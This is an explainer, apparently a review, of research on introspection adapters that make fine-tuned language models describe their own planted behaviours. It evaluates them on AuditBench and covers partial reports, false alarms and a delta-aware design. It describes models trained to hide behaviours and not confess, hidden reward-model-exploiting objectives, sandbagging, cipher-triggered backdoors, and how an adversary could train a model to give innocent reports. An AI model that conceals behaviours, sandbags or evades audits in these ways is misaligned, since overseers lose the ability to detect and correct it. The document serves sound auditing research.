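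−log σ(β[log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))])

Here p is the probability the model now gives a report, p₀ is the probability it gave after the supervised stage, σ is the S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The supervised stage only makes true reports more likely, while the preference stage also makes particular false reports less likely, including ones the model produced. In a comparison on seven categories, adding the preference stage increased the share of correct reports, most of all for harmful behaviours among distractions and for test models from outside the training categories.

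Larger models reported their behaviours more accurately. Across three sizes of Qwen3, the share of correct reports about new behaviours from familiar categories rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% with 14 billion. Without an introspection adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. Training on more categories also helped, but mainly with familiar kinds of behaviour. On the 14-billion-weight model, training on seven categories instead of one raised the share from 20.5% to 64.4%. On the unfamiliar models of AuditBench, described below, the share rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off.

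A rank-1 introspection adapter in a single layer achieved 69% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter in every layer. Shenoy and colleagues infer from this that a fine-tuned model already contains information about its own behaviour, and that the introspection adapter only brings it out.

### AuditBench

The main test of introspection adapters is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a public set of 56 test models. Three of AuditBench's developers also worked on introspection adapters. The models contain 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

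Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one adapter on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and another on 40,000 invented documents that described a model with the behaviour, such as reports of fictional evaluations.

Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. An automated system searched for prompts that produced confessions, and another language model rewrote the answers to remove them. For half the models, the researchers trained a second adapter on the rewritten answers and on conversations that showed the planted behaviour. For the other half, they also trained it against the original confessions. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession give 56 models, each the sum of the base weights and two adapters.

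The auditor is an agent running on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the test model and use one extra auditing tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it gives ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeds if another language model judges that any of them is right. Each combination of tool and test model gets 16 runs.

Shenoy and colleagues report that the agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the introspection adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. The best tool that uses a model's internals was the activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. With it, the agent succeeded in 44% of runs.

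The lead over other tools may have since disappeared. In the current version of their paper, Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for a tool that has a separate language model write many text openings, which the test model continues outside the usual chat format. The two scores come from different sets of 896 runs. Even if all the runs in each set were independent, each score would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a one-point difference means little. The text-completion tool also doesn't need hundreds of specially trained models.

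The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs just by chatting, so a good part of the 59% doesn't depend on the introspection adapter. The scoring also ignores wrong guesses, so AuditBench measures how often an audit finds something real but not how often it raises a false alarm. An agent that names the real behaviour and nine imaginary ones gets full marks, though a firm would have to investigate all ten.

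The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had made the test model. Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison did not include introspection adapters. Across the tools it did include, the agent's average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group, which were models trained on documents, with a second adapter that did not learn from the original confessions. The average fell to 22.2% on models trained on conversations and then against their original confessions, where no tool beat plain chatting by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group a real adapter with an unwanted behaviour would resemble.

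The score also depends on how well the agent uses its tool. Agents that could use a basic version of text completion never tried it in two thirds of their runs. In another case, the model being tested cheated on programming tests, and a tool found features in it related to the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The tools might rank differently with a more capable agent.

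The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, but that training did not include an introspection adapter. Shenoy and colleagues have published theirs, so someone who wants to hide a behaviour could train an adapter that makes the model give innocent reports even with the introspection adapter attached. A high score on AuditBench is little evidence that the introspection adapter would reveal the behaviour in that case.

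### Partial reports

One harder test used a model with a hidden objective. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the original model, which researchers trained to exploit errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Shenoy and colleagues tested a reconstruction of it with 52 known habits that all serve this objective. Over 100 questions, the model reported 16 of the 52 habits with the introspection adapter and two without it. But its reports never included the objective that connected the habits.

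In the 2025 experiment, three of four human teams did find the objective. They used several techniques and worked on a different model, so the comparison isn't direct, but it suggests that someone has to read the list of reported habits and work out what they have in common. Most of the test models used to train the introspection adapter had only one behaviour to report, and the training did not reward finding a common cause.

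The reports were also incomplete for nine models that complied with harmful requests written in a cipher but behaved normally in plain English. Shenoy and colleagues had another language model condense each model's reports into five guesses. In 57.8% of attempts, one of the five correctly described the weakened refusals, but none of the reports mentioned the cipher. The reports in Goel and colleagues' experiments also described the behaviour without its trigger.

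The evidence on sandbagging is weaker still. The UK AI Security Institute made two models that deliberately underperform, which ten detection methods had failed to identify reliably. With an introspection adapter attached, 33.0% of the models' reports claimed some kind of sandbagging. The same claim appeared in 15.8% of reports from AuditBench models that do not sandbag.

By these figures, a sandbagging model is about 2.1 times as likely to produce such a report as one that does not sandbag. If a firm thought there was a 1% chance that its model was sandbagging, one report should raise that to about 2%. Asking the same model many times would measure precisely how often it produces such reports, but the firm would still need to know how much that rate varies among models that do not sandbag.

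The details of the reports were also wrong. They typically described a model that fails one category of questions unless given a password, the pattern in the introspection adapter's training set. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter may be responding to an unrelated feature that the sandbagging models share with that set. They had no harmless model of the same size to use as a control.

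### False reports

The introspection adapter also makes the unaltered base model describe behaviours it does not have. Shenoy and colleagues call the false-positive rate high and write that many of the reports about the base model repeat behaviours from the training set. A firm that attached the introspection adapter to a harmless support adapter could therefore get a confident report of a fault that does not exist.

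The training data make such errors likely because each of the 682 test models had a planted behaviour to describe, so "nothing has changed" was never the correct answer. The preference stage, which rewards correct descriptions over incorrect ones, also includes only models with a behaviour to describe. Some of the models with rare quirks had not shown their quirk when the researchers tested them, but leaving those models out made no significant difference in a small comparison. Adding unaltered models, and adapters trained on ordinary data without side effects, would address the problem more directly.

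The introspection adapter's reports depend partly on which categories it was trained on. Shenoy and colleagues compared different sets of training categories and found that including the harmless roles lowered the average share of correct reports about misaligned AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suggest that training on many helpful models made the adapter less likely to report harmful behavior in general. If so, including these roles might also reduce false accusations, and a developer would have to trade those against missed harmful behavior.

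Narrower questions may get more reliable answers. Shenoy and colleagues trained one introspection adapter partly on yes-or-no questions about whether the model had particular behaviours, including some it did not have. With this adapter, the model answered over 90% of such questions correctly. The software firm could ask in this way whether its support adapter promises refunds against policy, though the firm would have to think of the question first.

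A true report may also describe something the audited adapter did not cause. To test this, Shenoy and colleagues treated each of two AuditBench models as a new base. They planted other behaviours in copies of it, trained an introspection adapter on those copies, and then attached that adapter to the new base itself. The two bases reported their AuditBench behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour came from the audited adapter. The models had never disclosed these behaviours when asked directly. The introspection adapter thus produces reports of changes more often than reports of behaviour already in the base, but it produces both. The firm should ask the base model the same questions, with the same introspection adapter attached, and disregard whatever appears in both sets of reports.

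### Side effects nobody planted

Researchers chose and planted the behaviours in all these test models. The firm is more likely to face a side effect of ordinary training. Yoshida and colleagues mention a developer in almost exactly the firm's position, who trains a customer-support model on ordinary dialogue and wonders whether its refusals have weakened. They trained introspection adapters to report the safety shifts they had measured in 213 public adapters.

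They also changed the design. In a standard introspection adapter, the output of each matrix is

h = W₀x + Δh + B′A′x

where Δh is the audited adapter's contribution, and A′ and B′ belong to the introspection adapter. A′ receives only the layer's input x. It has no separate access to Δh, which it can detect only through the effects of earlier layers on x.

The delta-aware introspection adapter receives the base model's output and the audited adapter's output separately:

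h = W₀x + B″[A₁N(W₀x) ; A₂N(Δh)]

N is layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales a vector to give its entries a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then applies a trained adjustment. A₁ and A₂ reduce the two normalised vectors to short lists of numbers. The semicolon means that the two lists are joined into one, which B″ expands back to the size of the layer's output. An unmerged adapter already computes W₀x and Δh separately, so this calculation needs no extra pass through the model.

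Yoshida and colleagues asked each adapted model how its safety had changed in a given category, such as fraud. They compared the answers with those of a probe, a small classifier that predicts the same label from the model's activations. No uploader's adapters appeared in both the training and the test set. Each average in the table combines eight figures, covering two base models, three or five possible labels, and two measures of success.

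| Average score | New adapters, familiar categories | Familiar adapters, new categories | New adapters, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-aware introspection adapter | 52.1 | 52.3 | 41.3 |
| Standard introspection adapter | 51.9 | 49.4 | 35.3 |
| Probe | 48.5 | 54.1 | 36.8 |
| Always guessing the commonest label | 39.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
| Question asked without an introspection adapter | 12.9 | 14.6 | 14.9 |

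In the hardest test, with both new adapters and new categories, the standard design scored lower than the probe and only 1.6 points higher than always guessing the most common label. The delta-aware design did better, but mostly on one of the two base models. On Qwen3-14B, it correctly named the direction of the shift (safer, riskier or unchanged) 56.3% of the time, compared with 48.4% for guessing the most common label. On Gemma3-12B-it, the figures were 51.9% and 51.0%. With five labels, it was slightly less accurate on Gemma than guessing the most common label.

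The constant guess scores lower on the average than on accuracy alone because half of the averaged figures are macro-F1 scores. Macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for each label, so a method that never uses two of the three labels gets zero for both. The test set is also small, with only about a tenth of the 213 adapters, or perhaps ten for each base model. Yoshida and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, which measures how much the result varies between training runs but not how much it would vary with other test adapters.

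Unlike the probe, an introspection adapter can write a description of what changed. Yoshida and colleagues had a language model summarise the behavioural changes in each category ten times and scored the introspection adapters' reports against these summaries for coverage and precision. The standard and delta-aware designs both scored much higher than the fine-tuned models alone, and the delta-aware design consistently scored higher than the standard one.

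Because the delta-aware formula normalises Δh, an adapter would produce practically the same report at half strength as at full strength, although its side effects may differ greatly. If the firm doubles the strength of the audited adapter, Δh doubles at the first matrix, but N(2Δh) equals N(Δh) unless Δh is close to zero. The output of that matrix stays the same, so the next one receives the same input, and so on through the model. Removing the normalisation isn't an easy solution, since it lowered the macro-F1 score for five labels on Qwen from 32.5 to 24.1 in the hardest test. The firm could check how much this matters by measuring one adapter's safety shifts at several strengths and comparing them with the reports.

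### Using one adapter to measure another

Customers use a model with weights θ₀ + Δ, but the report comes from a model with weights θ₀ + Δ + A, where A is the introspection adapter. Goel and colleagues warn that A could interfere with Δ, the change it is supposed to describe. An AuditBench model already has two adapters, so A is the third.

The method relies on some interaction between the reporting adapter, A, and the adapter being audited. Without any interaction in the next-token scores, A would change a given token's score by the same amount whichever adapter was being audited. It could then make the model more likely to report a fault only if the model was already close to reporting it. An audit needs to check whether the interaction also distorts the report.

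The delta-aware design changes the audited model considerably, so the model that writes the report no longer computes what the customers' model computes. The design's formula contains W₀x but not Δh by itself, so the audited adapter affects each output only through N, A₂ and B″. Adding Δh back lowered macro-F1 from 32.5 to 26.6, although scores varied widely between training runs. The report can still be correct even though it comes from a different computation, as is true of a probe's output.

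Yoshida and colleagues traced where the reports come from by patching, which means replacing one part of a computation with the same part from another run. They used ten pairs of adapted models, with one model in each pair safer than the base and the other riskier. Just before the model wrote "safer" or "riskier", they replaced one audited adapter's outputs with the other's. This moved the answer toward the other model's in the delta-aware design, but in the standard design the effect was smaller and sometimes moved the answer away from it. In both designs, the outputs of the base weights in late feedforward blocks affected the answer more, but those outputs depend on what the audited adapter did in earlier layers.

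The closest experiment on whether measuring something changes it used much simpler reports. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters to make small language models report their own internal signals, such as the activation of one neuron while reading a given word. On ordinary text, the reports matched the true values well. The researchers then replaced the neuron's activation with a random value during the run. The reports now matched signals in late layers no better than chance, except for signals from the end of the text.

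The models had apparently learned to predict the neuron's usual activation from the text without reading the neuron itself. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass. An introspection adapter could make a similar mistake by learning, for example, that models with a certain writing style tend to have a certain planted behaviour. Its reports would then be correct on test models made the same way as its training models, but wrong on others. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, training on altered activations as well as natural ones largely fixed the problem, and the reports also became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text.

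Tang and colleagues also tried to stop the adapter from changing the values it was meant to report by switching it off while the model read the text and on again for the question. The reports were still about as accurate on ordinary text, but on altered values they fell to chance level for every layer. Tang and colleagues conclude that the adapter has to modify the part of the model where the signal arises before the model can truly report it. If this also holds for introspection adapters, an auditor cannot get a faithful report without disturbing what is being reported. It may not hold, because one neuron's activation is very different from a tendency to flatter people, and the main experiments used models with only one or two billion weights.

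Training a model to explain itself can also change how it behaves. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether its answer to a question would change if they removed a hint. The explanations used as training targets came from the model before this training. A KL penalty kept its behaviour close to the original, but some drift remained. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. In similar experiments, they matched it 82% of the time for moral judgments and 63% for refusals.

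For most purposes that is a good result, since the model describes itself as it now is. In an audit, though, the report would describe the model with the introspection adapter attached, which no customer uses. Without the penalty, behaviour drifted further and the explanations fitted the original model better. This is the closer comparison, because the supervised stage for introspection adapters has no such penalty. But Guo and colleagues mainly used full fine-tuning, and trained each model to explain only itself.

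A fairly simple direct test would be to measure how often each AuditBench model shows its planted behaviour with and without the introspection adapter, then check whether the reports are less accurate where the difference is larger. No published experiment seems to have done this.

The firm can use each report to choose a behavioural test, then run that test with the introspection adapter detached. If the support adapter is reported to play down safety risks, the firm can check by asking the model that customers use several hundred questions about safety. This doesn't work for a backdoor if the report leaves out the trigger. The firm can't produce the behaviour without it, so finding nothing wouldn't show that the adapter has no backdoor.
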